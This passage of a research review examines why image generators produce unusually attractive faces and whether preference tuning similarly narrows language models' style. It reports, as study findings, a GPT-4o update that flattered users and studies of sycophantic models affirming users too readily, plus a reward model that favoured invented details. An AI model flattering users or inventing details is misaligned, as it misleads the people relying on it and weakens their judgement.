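P(word) is the share of captions that contain the word, and P(high score) is the share of images that score at least 6.5. The numerator is the share of images with both. If the word and the score were unrelated, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be zero. A positive PMI means the word appears among high-scoring images more often than expected by chance.

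Of the identity terms they tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common among the high-scoring images than expected. The researchers also scored 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 reached 6.5. In a separate collection of 81,444 mostly modern artworks, portraits, landscapes and cityscapes made up 39% of the images but 73% of those that reached 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings in that collection reached that score.

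The predictor gives higher scores to realistic pictures and to pictures captioned as showing women. The audit did not test whether it scores attractive women higher than plain ones. The face-editing experiment by Mannering and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Of the 40 attributes they edited, blond hair had the strongest correlation with the predictor's score, at 0.37, followed by a pointy nose, earrings and arched eyebrows. Adding a moustache lowered the score, with a correlation of −0.31. "Attractive" was not among the top five, so its correlation can't have been stronger than about 0.31. The correlation between "attractive" and PickScore's score was 0.64.

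Mannering and colleagues used the predictor as a control for human preferences, but Schuhmann's account shows that it too was trained on ratings of how much people liked images, so CLIP is the better control. The predictor differs from a reward model such as PickScore mainly because it was trained on scores for single images, most of them photographs, instead of choices between generated ones.

Even a weak bias could matter when the filter removes most of the data. If attractiveness and the predictor's score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, keeping the top quarter of face pictures would raise average attractiveness by about 0.4 standard deviations, a third of the gap that Alvero and colleagues measured under SCUT. A correlation of 0.3 is probably near the upper limit, because scores for ordinary pictures also depend on the background, lighting and style. With a correlation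 of 0.1, the rise would be only 0.13 standard deviations.

It isn't clear how far this applies to current generators. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have become more secretive about their data. Stability AI's description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The synthetic data could also contribute to attractiveness, since a model trained on another generator's pictures can learn that generator's tendency to produce attractive faces.

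### Fine-tuning on hand-picked pictures

Developers can apply a much stricter filter after the main training. LAION's highest-scoring subset contains the 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5, about one in 3,800 of its images with English captions. Taylor and colleagues report that researchers widely use this subset for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set. With the same correlation of 0.3, faces selected this strictly would be about 1.1 standard deviations more attractive than average.

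People can also choose the pictures a model trains on. Meta's image generator Emu made this approach well known in 2023. After training on more than a billion images, it learned from a few thousand that people had picked for their visual quality. Flux Krea, a 2025 model, also learned from hand-picked pictures.

This stage still trains the model by imitation, so, unlike preference tuning, it stops changing the model once the model's output matches the chosen pictures. If one in ten of the people in those pictures looks plain, the model should learn to draw plain people about that often.

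The result therefore depends on who picks the pictures and what they are looking for. Someone who wants striking photographs might choose a weathered old face over a smooth young one. Flux Krea's strong results in the tests by Guo and colleagues suggest that training on selected pictures need not make a model more conventional. Neither example shows how this stage changes the attractiveness of faces, because neither includes ratings from before and after it.

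### Average faces are attractive

A generator might also draw attractive faces because blended faces tend to look good. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton combined photographs of criminals to look for a criminal type and, according to *Perception and Deception*, found the combined face more attractive than the individual ones. *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* summarises the standard modern study, in which Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman (1990) found composite faces more attractive than most of the faces they had blended.

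A statistically average face differs from an average-looking person's face, which has the usual number of small oddities, such as a slightly crooked nose or uneven eyes. Suppose 100 independent measurements describe a face, and each varies around the population average with a standard deviation of 1. A typical person is then about 10 units (the square root of 100) from the average face, and almost everyone is between 8 and 12 units away. A blend of 16 people's faces is only about 2.5 units away, because blending removes most of the oddities.

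Blending also smooths the skin and makes faces more symmetrical, which could explain the effect without any preference for average features. But the study of Czech faces cites experiments in which averageness still increased attractiveness after researchers controlled for both.

However, the most attractive faces are not average. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* describes an experiment that started with a composite of attractive faces and exaggerated its distinctive features. People found the exaggerated version more attractive than the full composite. So a generator that drew only average faces should draw good-looking people, but not exceptionally beautiful ones. Averageness is therefore a poor explanation for Playground 2.5, a 2024 generator whose average face scored higher than the average professional fashion model under both of the main programs Alvero and colleagues used.

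A perfect base model would generate crooked noses as often as they appeared in its training pictures. Averageness can therefore explain the bias only if the model learns unusual features poorly or if something later removes them.

StyleGAN2, an older generator, gives a rough idea of how large such an effect might be. It draws faces without prompts or preference tuning, and was trained to make pictures that a second network couldn't tell from real photographs. Alvero and colleagues scored 211 of its faces and 45,676 photographs from FFHQ, the collection usually used to train it. The StyleGAN2 faces scored higher than the photographs by 0.45 standard deviations under SCUT and 0.39 under MEBeauty. Faces from current generators scored higher than the same photographs by 1.25 and 0.87.

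Imitation alone may therefore make faces somewhat more attractive than the training pictures, though by less than half of the current gap. The comparison doesn't show that averageness is the reason. Unlike the other two, the third scoring program scored StyleGAN2 faces above those from current generators. Alvero and colleagues therefore don't treat these figures as a breakdown of the modern effect's causes.

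Direct evidence that generated faces look average is also mixed. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites Miller and colleagues' suggestion that people see faces from StyleGAN-type generators as more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used a diffusion model and a more racially varied set of faces, raters found the generated faces more distinctive than the real ones. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* reports that participants found generated faces more attractive and remembered them better, which is hard to reconcile with the faces looking more average.

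Averageness should also make faces of every racial group more attractive by about the same amount, if the model has learned each group equally well. In the audit by Alvero and colleagues, the gain in attractiveness from photographs to generated faces was about 0.7 standard deviations larger for white faces than for Black faces, under both main programs. Either the models learned Black faces less well, or something besides averaging affected attractiveness.

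### Settings that reduce variety

Developers often deliberately give up some variety when they generate pictures. StyleGAN2's truncation setting pulls the model's internal description of a face toward the average. *On Attribution of Deepfakes* (2020) explains that values closer to 1 give more diverse but lower-quality pictures, and uses 0.7. If the model's internal features behaved like the 100 measurements above, a value of 0.7 would move a typical face from 10 units from the average to 7, about as close as a blend of two people. *On the Applicability of Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2021) confirms that low values limit how much the generated people differ.

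Diffusion models use guidance, the setting that Kirstain and colleagues linked to more vivid pictures. In idealised form, guidance changes the probability of a picture *x* to:

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · P(prompt | x)^w

Here p(x) is the probability that the model would produce the picture without a prompt, P(prompt | x) is how likely the prompt is as a description of the picture, and *w* is the guidance scale. When *w* is 1, the model samples pictures for the prompt in the proportions it learned. Higher values favour pictures that fit the prompt unusually well.

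Suppose a model without a prompt draws equal numbers of women with and without heavy make-up, and is then given the prompt "a portrait of a woman". If pictures with make-up are 1.5 times as likely to have that description, they will outnumber the others by 1.5 to one without extra guidance. At a scale of 5, which Mannering and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ratio becomes 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to one. Real guidance only approximates this formula, but it can exaggerate a small difference in the training data even if nobody expressed a preference.

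Guidance may be pulling faces away from the average in this example. It favours whatever distinguishes pictures of women from other pictures, which could produce something like the exaggerated composites. If guidance is an important cause, the same model should draw plainer people when the user turns the guidance scale down to 1. This would be easy to test on an open model. Alvero and colleagues used each open model's default settings, so we can't tell from their audit how much of the gap comes from guidance.

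### Prompt rewriting and safety rules

Commercial products often add further steps between the user and the generator, such as prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands a short request. OpenAI used it to make the people in DALL·E 3's pictures more varied, but it could also turn "a woman" into "a professional portrait of a woman in soft light", which would produce better-looking people. Dinkar and colleagues compared short and expanded prompts but did not ask for attractiveness ratings, so their study can't settle whether expansion has this effect.

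Another possible cause is a safety rule against demeaning depictions. Under such a rule, a product might refuse or soften a request for an "ugly woman". This could explain why the Reddit user kept getting attractive characters from DALL·E, but there is no direct evidence that it does. It would not explain why prompts that never mention looks produce attractive people. GPT Image 2 drew an unattractive face when Mannering and colleagues asked for one, so OpenAI does not block all such requests.

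If these product layers were the main cause, faces from commercial services should look better than those from open-weight models, which users can run without them, but the scoring programs do not show this. Under SCUT, the nine consumer systems that Alvero and colleagues tested beat photographs by an average of 0.72 standard deviations, and the 18 open-weight models by 1.49. Human raters saw little difference between the two groups, with an average gap over photographs of 1.24 points for the consumer systems and 1.08 for the 14 open-weight models with enough rated images. Rewriting and safety rules may matter for particular requests or products, but generators don't need them to produce attractive faces.

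### Measuring each cause separately

Comparing different models can't show how much each cause contributes because, as Alvero and colleagues point out, a new release can change the training data, filtering, preference tuning and architecture all at once. A better study would follow one generator through its development, starting with portraits of a random sample of the population. Raters who didn't know where the faces came from would judge them at every stage.

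| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Population portraits and unfiltered web portraits | Selection on the web |
| Unfiltered and filtered training portraits | Filtering by predicted appeal |
| Filtered portraits and the base model's faces without extra guidance | Averageness and other errors of imitation |
| The base model without and with its usual guidance | Guidance |
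| The model before and after fine-tuning on hand-picked pictures | The taste of the people who chose them |
| The model before and after preference tuning | Rater preference during tuning |
| The model used directly and through the finished product | Prompt rewriting and safety rules |

The prompts would have to match the photographs' captions, or a change in the kind of people requested could look like a change in attractiveness. The order of the stages also matters, because if filtering has already removed most plain faces, preference tuning has less to change and will seem less important than it would on its own. To correct for this, developers would need to train some versions without one of the stages, which is expensive for a large model.

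None of these studies makes the whole comparison. Mannering and colleagues covered preference tuning for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a small face generator, and the StyleGAN2 figures roughly cover the step from training photographs to generated faces. Neither began with a random sample of the public. Developers could make much more of the comparison than outsiders can, because they have the training pictures and can keep a copy of the model from each stage.

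## Does the same thing happen to text?

Tuned language models differ from human writers more than their base models do in several measurable ways, and raters seem to like some of these differences. But it's harder to attribute this to raters than it is with attractive faces. The measured preferences are small, and most tuned language models have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers to requests. Developers often release only the base model and the finished version, so comparing the two shows the combined effect of instruction tuning and training on rater preferences.

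### Grammar and vocabulary

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs and film scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with the human author's next 500 words, using 66 features of grammar and style. The models were two base versions of Meta's Llama 3, two tuned versions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

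The tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "smiling at the crowd, she left the stage", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used them most, at 5.3 times the human rate. It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") as people did. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates. Larger models were generally no closer than smaller ones.

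The differences in vocabulary were larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are normal in fiction but odd in a newspaper or an academic paper.

Base models don't write exactly like people either. A classifier using all 66 features could typically distinguish any one of the models from human writers with 93% to 98% accuracy. A simpler classifier, which only added up the separate features, was about as accurate on the tuned models but only about 75% accurate on the base ones.

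Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuning introduced most of the unusual style. They can't say which part of the tuning was responsible, because the companies don't publish the details. Raters' preferences are one possible cause, and the tasks the models practised, such as summarising, are another.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, compared base and tuned versions of six families of open models. Each model continued 42,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, all written before ChatGPT came out. For each word, the researchers measured how often it appeared in a 50-word stretch of text, then calculated a score:

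TPS = min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

T, B and H are the shares of tuned, base and human stretches of text that contain the word. If a word appears in 20% of tuned stretches, 12% of base ones and 10% of human ones, the tuned and base shares differ by 8 points and the base and human shares by 2, so the score is 8 − 2, or 6 percentage points. High-scoring words included "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial".

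Across all words, the tuned model was closer to human usage than its base model in five of the six families. When only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted, the order reversed in four families, and the tuned models' advantage shrank in the others.

The method probably makes the base models look worse than they are. The researchers had every model choose its most likely next word each time, so a base model keeps using a word that is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) score also can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning.

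The tuned style is also less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared two generations of models with *New York Times* articles from two years. The newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammar and especially of vocabulary than the older, untuned ones, while the newspaper's writing had changed little. The two generations probably differed in more than tuning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

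The same habits appear when people use a model to help them write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and a third more adjectives. Even when the models made only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%.

### Do raters like the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025) tested the link to raters directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first looked for words that the tuned version of a small Llama 3.2 model used more often than the base version when continuing 9,853 PubMed abstracts.

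| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Tuned model, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The increases are large but imprecise. The base model produced about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means the word appeared only once or twice. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the original abstracts were about radar.

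For the rating experiment, the tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers scored each version by counting its listed words, giving more weight to those that had increased most. They removed versions with notorious words such as "delve", then chose 30 pairs of versions that differed widely in score but were nearly the same length.

The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. Nearly half failed attention checks, answered too quickly or finished too few items. The rest made 4,039 choices and picked the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

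Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats the choices as independent even though each person made about 19 of them. They also ran a model that allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported p-value appears to test whether the average choice differs from zero, when it should test whether it differs from 50%. Their published figures put the average about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance in roughly one experiment in eight. The preference may be real, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

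The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, is also the opposite of what rater preference would predict. Participants chose the higher-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does. That doesn't explain why the word is overused, unless the raters who trained Llama had different tastes.

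Even a preference this small could have a noticeable effect after training. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 52.4% win rate is a reward difference of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, as in the faces example, the preferred version would become 2.6 times as common relative to the other. The increases in the table are far larger, so either the KL penalty was much weaker or something else contributed.

There is even less evidence for other claims about the style of chatbots. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that RLHF is probably the main reason models so often deny one description to assert another. The paper acknowledges that it inferred this from studies of single words because it had no base models to compare. It also suggests that models learn this pattern from advertising copy and motivational posts on the web.

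### Do people prefer replies that sound less human?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured a kind of human-likeness and people's preferences in the same data. Their score, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate whether a text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

HumT = log [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

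The score is positive for "Hello!" and negative for computer code. The scores broadly agreed with four annotators' judgements of whether texts sounded human.

On matched prompts, people's answers scored higher for human-like tone than language models' answers. Cheng and colleagues then compared the preferred and rejected replies in five preference datasets totalling hundreds of thousands of examples. In all five, the preferred replies had a slightly less human-like tone. The difference was largest, at 4%, in PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in 75 countries. For greetings, however, the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like.

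People may have preferred these replies for their accuracy rather than their tone. The two replies in a pair often came from different models, and some weaker models gave answers that were both chattier and worse. In one example, raters preferred a reply that identified the model as an AI with no physical form to one that gave the model's age as 30.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to tune a Llama 3 model on 500 pairs in which raters had preferred the less human-sounding reply, and the model's tone became less human. As a control, they tuned another copy of the original model on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone. That copy's tone also became less human, so ordinary preference data can have this effect without anyone intending it.

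When annotators compared the first tuned model with the original, they preferred the tuned model for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some annotators found the original friendlier and more engaging. Others said the tuned model got to the point faster, or disliked hearing an AI claim to be sorry.

HumT measures only tone. Recipes and instruction manuals score low even though people write them, and Cheng and colleagues found that web text in general scores lower than chatbot replies. The study therefore shows that raters tend to choose a more impersonal tone, but it can't show whether tuned models produce each kind of text as often as people do.

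### Raters favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a different reason for the loss of variety. They argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. According to the summary of this finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct.

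To see what this does in training, suppose the reward for a response is u(x) + α ln p₀(x). Here u(x) is how good raters find the response apart from its familiarity, p₀(x) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives:

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x)/β)

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the tuned model's probabilities for them are the base model's probabilities raised to a power above one and rescaled.

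If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. Two equally good answers that the base model gives 60% and 40% of the time are then given 88% and 12% of the time by the tuned model, because 0.6⁵ is about 7.6 times 0.4⁵. With more options, the most likely answer can gain even more. If a base model tells one joke 19% of the time and nine others 9% of the time each, the tuned model tells the first joke 82% of the time.

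The bias behind this is mild. With α at 0.4, raters would choose a response that is twice as likely as the alternative under the base model only 57% of the time. As with pooled tastes, collecting more votes wouldn't remove the bias.

Some of the bias may come from the reward model instead of the raters. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every one-token answer (a token is a word or fragment of a word) to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. The models overvalued common tokens. Their rankings of the answers differed quite a lot, partly depending on the language model each was built from. A reward model could therefore inherit a bias towards common words from its base model, much as image reward models may inherit stereotypes from CLIP.

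Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. One version of the prompt, given by VentureBeat, is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives a typical list, which contains several different jokes. Zhang and colleagues report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with ordinary prompting, without reducing factual accuracy or safety.

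Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list of answers, and asking for their probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how much of the range of possible answers each kind of request covered. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for many answers covered 92.8% and the same request with probabilities covered 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Zhang and colleagues' original wording did worse than the plain request with both models.

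Either way, the model could still produce varied answers. Tuning had made the less typical ones rare for ordinary requests, but a different request could bring many of them back.

### Searching for biases in text reward models

Researchers can also check a reward model for biases before anyone trains a language model on its scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied an open reward model trained partly on 160,800 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a language model to label features of each reply, then regression to estimate how much each feature changed the score.

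The reward model scored a harmless reply 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, other things being equal. It scored an eloquent reply 0.81 points higher, although nobody had asked raters to reward eloquence. Before training on the raters' votes, an earlier version of the model gave eloquence 1.40 points, so the training reduced this bias, perhaps because the raters had more important differences to judge.

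The finished reward model still disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. The language model that labelled the features often disagreed with the raters on the same pairs, so some of the raters' votes were probably mistakes or close calls.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search. A language model suggests features that the reward model might favour, based on replies and their scores. Other language models rewrite replies to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible, much as Mannering and colleagues edited one attribute of a face at a time. The system keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

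Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time topped a leading ranking of reward models. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new prompts. The search that found the strangest one began with a typing error in one reply. Typing errors and repeated words lowered the reward model's scores, but extra spaces between words raised them. In replies about politics, the model often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. It also gave higher scores to answers that invented details about events that had never happened.

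These are mostly errors in the reward model, since few people would choose triple spacing. The search counts a feature as a bias only if the reward model favours it and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not. So a similar search on an image reward model would probably miss a preference for attractive faces if the judge shared it.

### Flattery

The best-known case of a language model becoming too pleasing is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

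In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

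The trial and the thumbs ratings measured roughly the same thing, so one was a poor check on the other. The account doesn't show how much of the change came from user ratings, because OpenAI combined several changes in one update.

In a later study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and a different group of colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more. They also became more convinced that they were right in personal conflicts and less willing to make amends.

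Part of the human comparison came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and strangers there may be blunter than a friend. Developers have released newer models since. But these results are closer to the evidence on faces than the word studies are, because people clearly preferred the replies that were less like what other people would say.

### Predicting people and passing as one

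The loss of variety matters most when a language model stands in for a group of people, as when a researcher uses one to predict survey answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared several models' answers with those of Americans in opinion polls. Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less well overall than base models did. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, including more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, although public opinion was far more divided.

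Those models are long out of date, and models do not always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's answers can also be more varied than the human answers it is supposed to match. After training by imitation, whether the answers were too varied or not varied enough depended on the model and the dataset.

Tuned models can also be very good at seeming human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act as a young, internet-savvy person, but only 36% of the time without that persona.

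The model was the same in both conditions, so its default manner was much of what gave it away. This fits the results from asking for lists and suggests that tuning changes a model's default behaviour more than its abilities.

But a five-minute chat is a fairly easy test of style. Reinhart and colleagues gave every model 500 words to imitate, and the tuned models still overused the same constructions. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that prompting only slightly reduced some of the differences. A model with a persona can convince someone reading a few short messages even if its grammar still differs from a human writer's.

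### Where the comparison with faces breaks down

A portrait is supposed to show a person, so an image generator that rarely draws plain-looking people misrepresents what people look like. A chatbot's reply usually isn't supposed to represent what people would say. Someone who asks for the capital of Malawi wants the right answer, and may prefer it without the hesitation or small talk of a human reply. Human-likeness matters more when a model writes dialogue, edits someone's essay or predicts survey answers.

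Raters may also judge a reply differently because they know a machine wrote it. Some annotators in the *HumT DumT* study objected to a model pretending to have feelings, and might have welcomed the same words from a person. This objection doesn't apply to generated portraits, because a pretty face doesn't imply that the generator has feelings.

The biases can also push in opposite directions. A preference for attractive faces moves a generator away from the most common kind of face, while typicality bias moves a language model toward its most common answers. Each answer may then closely resemble something a person would write, even though the answers as a whole are much less varied. Typicality bias could explain why a model keeps telling the same joke, but it can't explain why the tuned Llama model writes "nuanced" so often, since the base model almost never used the word.

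## Would different instructions to raters help?

Better instructions can probably weaken the bias toward attractive faces, but they did not remove it in the only direct test so far. Researchers have suggested several other changes to how they collect preference data, but hardly anyone has tested these on faces.

### What developers asked

Raters for the main image datasets were given quite different instructions. Kirstain and colleagues asked Pick-a-Pic users which image they personally preferred. They had also tried showing four images at a time, and two images without the option of a tie, but users agreed with each other most, and used the app most, when they saw two images and could declare a tie.

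For HPD v2, the dataset behind HPSv2, Wu and colleagues asked contractors to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". They also mentioned image quality and the match to the prompt, but contractors were to rank a more appealing and better-made image above one that matched the prompt better. They were to use the match to the prompt only to separate images that were about equally appealing. In one example, for the prompt of a cat with two horns, Wu and colleagues ranked a cat with elf ears instead of horns above a blurry, malformed cat.

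These rules may help explain why HPSv2.1 scores rose as faces stopped matching the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A contractor who followed them would rank an attractive face that didn't match the prompt above a plain face that did, so the reward model may have learned the preference its developers asked for.

Xu and colleagues used a longer procedure for ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward. For each prompt, an annotator:

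1. chooses a category for the prompt and ticks boxes if it is unclear or contains, for example, sexual or violent content;
2. scores each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity, and ticks boxes for faults such as blur or malformed bodies;
3. sorts the images into five slots from best to worst, with no more than two images in a slot.

The software rejects a ranking that contradicts the earlier scores. Annotators therefore have to look for particular faults in every image before they choose a favourite.

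Xu and colleagues told annotators to judge prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, and usually to give the last two more weight. But their instructions still relied partly on taste. They described an image that deserves 7 for fidelity as error-free and "beautiful and coordinated", and told annotators in difficult cases to ask themselves which image they would prefer to receive. They also counted images that cause psychological discomfort as harmful, which could count against a grotesque face even when the prompt asked for one.

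For HPDv3, the newest of these datasets, *HPSv3* (2025) reports that annotators chose images for their aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Reward model, and its correlation with an "attractive" edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Personal preference | Online volunteers | PickScore, 0.64 |
| HPD v2 | Aesthetic appeal and quality first, then match to the prompt | 57 contractors | HPSv2.1, 0.68 |
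| HPDv3 | Aesthetics, match to the prompt, coherence | Annotators who had passed a test based on artists' choices | HPSv3, 0.52 |
| ImageRewardDB | Match to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | Annotators hired through a professional company | ImageReward, 0.30 |

### Testing the wording

Mannering and colleagues suspected that wording might explain some of these differences, so they gave the two groups in their user study different instructions. They compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which orders all participants by bias and checks whether one group tends to come higher. People who ranked by "image fidelity/quality" showed less bias than people who ranked by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.028), but they still favoured attractive faces.

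This is modest evidence. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a larger bias under the aesthetic wording. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had a good reason to predict the direction, but someone should repeat the test with more than 47 people.

Mannering and colleagues also ran the simulated leaderboard separately for each instruction, which gives a rough idea of how much the wording helped, something the p-value doesn't show. When the generated faces were more attractive, they led the photographs by 131 Elo points under the aesthetic wording and 117 under the fidelity wording. When the photographs were more attractive, the photographs led by 24 points under the aesthetic wording and trailed by 3 under the fidelity wording. Switching which side was more attractive therefore moved the result by about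 155 points under the aesthetic wording and 115 under the fidelity wording, which is about a quarter less. This estimate assumes that the gaps in attractiveness were similar for both groups of raters.

Training could hide most of that improvement. In the example where raters choose the better-looking face 60% of the time, reducing the reward difference by a quarter lowers that rate to about 57.5%. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would then draw a plain face once in 500 pictures instead of once in 3,500, compared with one in five for the base model.

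### Is wording why ImageReward is less biased?

ImageReward has the weakest attractiveness bias of the five reward models, and its developers put the least emphasis on personal taste. That fits the result of the wording test. Mannering and colleagues suggest that its annotation procedure may also have helped, by making annotators think about quality and spend longer on each image.

But the datasets and models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward from BLIP, whereas PickScore and HPSv2 are based on CLIP. The annotators, prompts and image generators were different too, and Kirstain and colleagues had about four times as many comparisons as Xu and colleagues.

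ImageReward may also be less sensitive to changes in faces in general, which would make it look less biased about attractiveness whatever its developers told the raters. Of the 40 attributes that Mannering and colleagues edited, narrow eyes had the strongest effect on its score, with a correlation of −0.39, and the correlation for "attractive" was not much smaller in size. A low attractiveness bias also doesn't make the model safe in other respects, since its scores strongly favour white faces.

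A cleaner experiment would randomly assign raters to one of two sets of instructions, have both groups vote on the same images, and fit the same kind of reward model to each group's votes. This would show whether any effect of the wording on votes also appears in the reward model's scores, which the user study could not show.

### Scoring each quality separately

A single vote doesn't record why an image won. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated images overall and on six qualities: aesthetics, visible artefacts, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the image contained the objects in the prompt. Overall ratings correlated strongly with every quality except the last.

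So the image these raters called better was usually also the one they called better-looking, and the objects in the prompt seemed to matter least. That may be because both images usually contained the right objects, so they differed little in that respect.

With separate scores, a developer could train a generator on anatomy and prompt match and leave aesthetics out. This works only if raters can judge each quality independently, and the halo effect is a reason to doubt that they can. Someone who finds a face attractive may also score its anatomy higher. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, one person gave all the ratings for a pair, so a general liking for one image could have raised all its scores. Having different people rate each quality would prevent that, but an attractive face could still influence the person rating anatomy.

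The fidelity scores for ImageReward show a similar overlap. Xu and colleagues found that images picked by the LAION-Aesthetics predictor scored higher on fidelity than images picked by CLIP or BLIP. This didn't surprise them, because they consider fidelity largely a matter of aesthetics.

Developers also have to use the separate scores they collect. Xu and colleagues collected three scores for each image but trained ImageReward on the final rankings. MPS was designed to learn a "multi-dimensional" preference, but it still favours attractive faces.

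### More time, a reference photograph, or a different question

Participants who spent longer on Mannering and colleagues' survey tended to show less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Even a clear relationship would be hard to interpret, since people who work slowly may also be more careful. Researchers could separate the effect of time from that of carefulness by setting a minimum viewing time for randomly chosen participants.

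A reference photograph might give raters something to judge by other than their own taste. No one seems to have tested this directly with faces. Mixing photographs in with the generated images is evidently not enough, because HPD v2 contains more than 28,000 photographs of everyday scenes and HPSv2.1 still has the strongest attractiveness bias. Wu and colleagues told their contractors that AI models had made the images, so the contractors had no reason to treat the photographs as a standard.

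A labelled reference would also introduce the taste of whoever chose it. If the photograph shows a film star, raters who look for the closest match will favour faces that resemble film stars.

Developers could instead ask raters which image looks more like an ordinary photograph. Attractive faces can have an advantage when raters are asked which image looks more real, but a studio portrait of a fashion model is real without being ordinary. The new question might therefore stop raters from favouring very attractive faces, though this too seems to be untested.

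If the question worked, the model would draw ordinary-looking people, but its crowds would be far less varied than real ones. Suppose raters choose an average face over a plain or attractive one 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, average faces would rise from 60% of the example model's outputs to 99%, while plain and attractive faces would each fall from 20% to about 0.6%.

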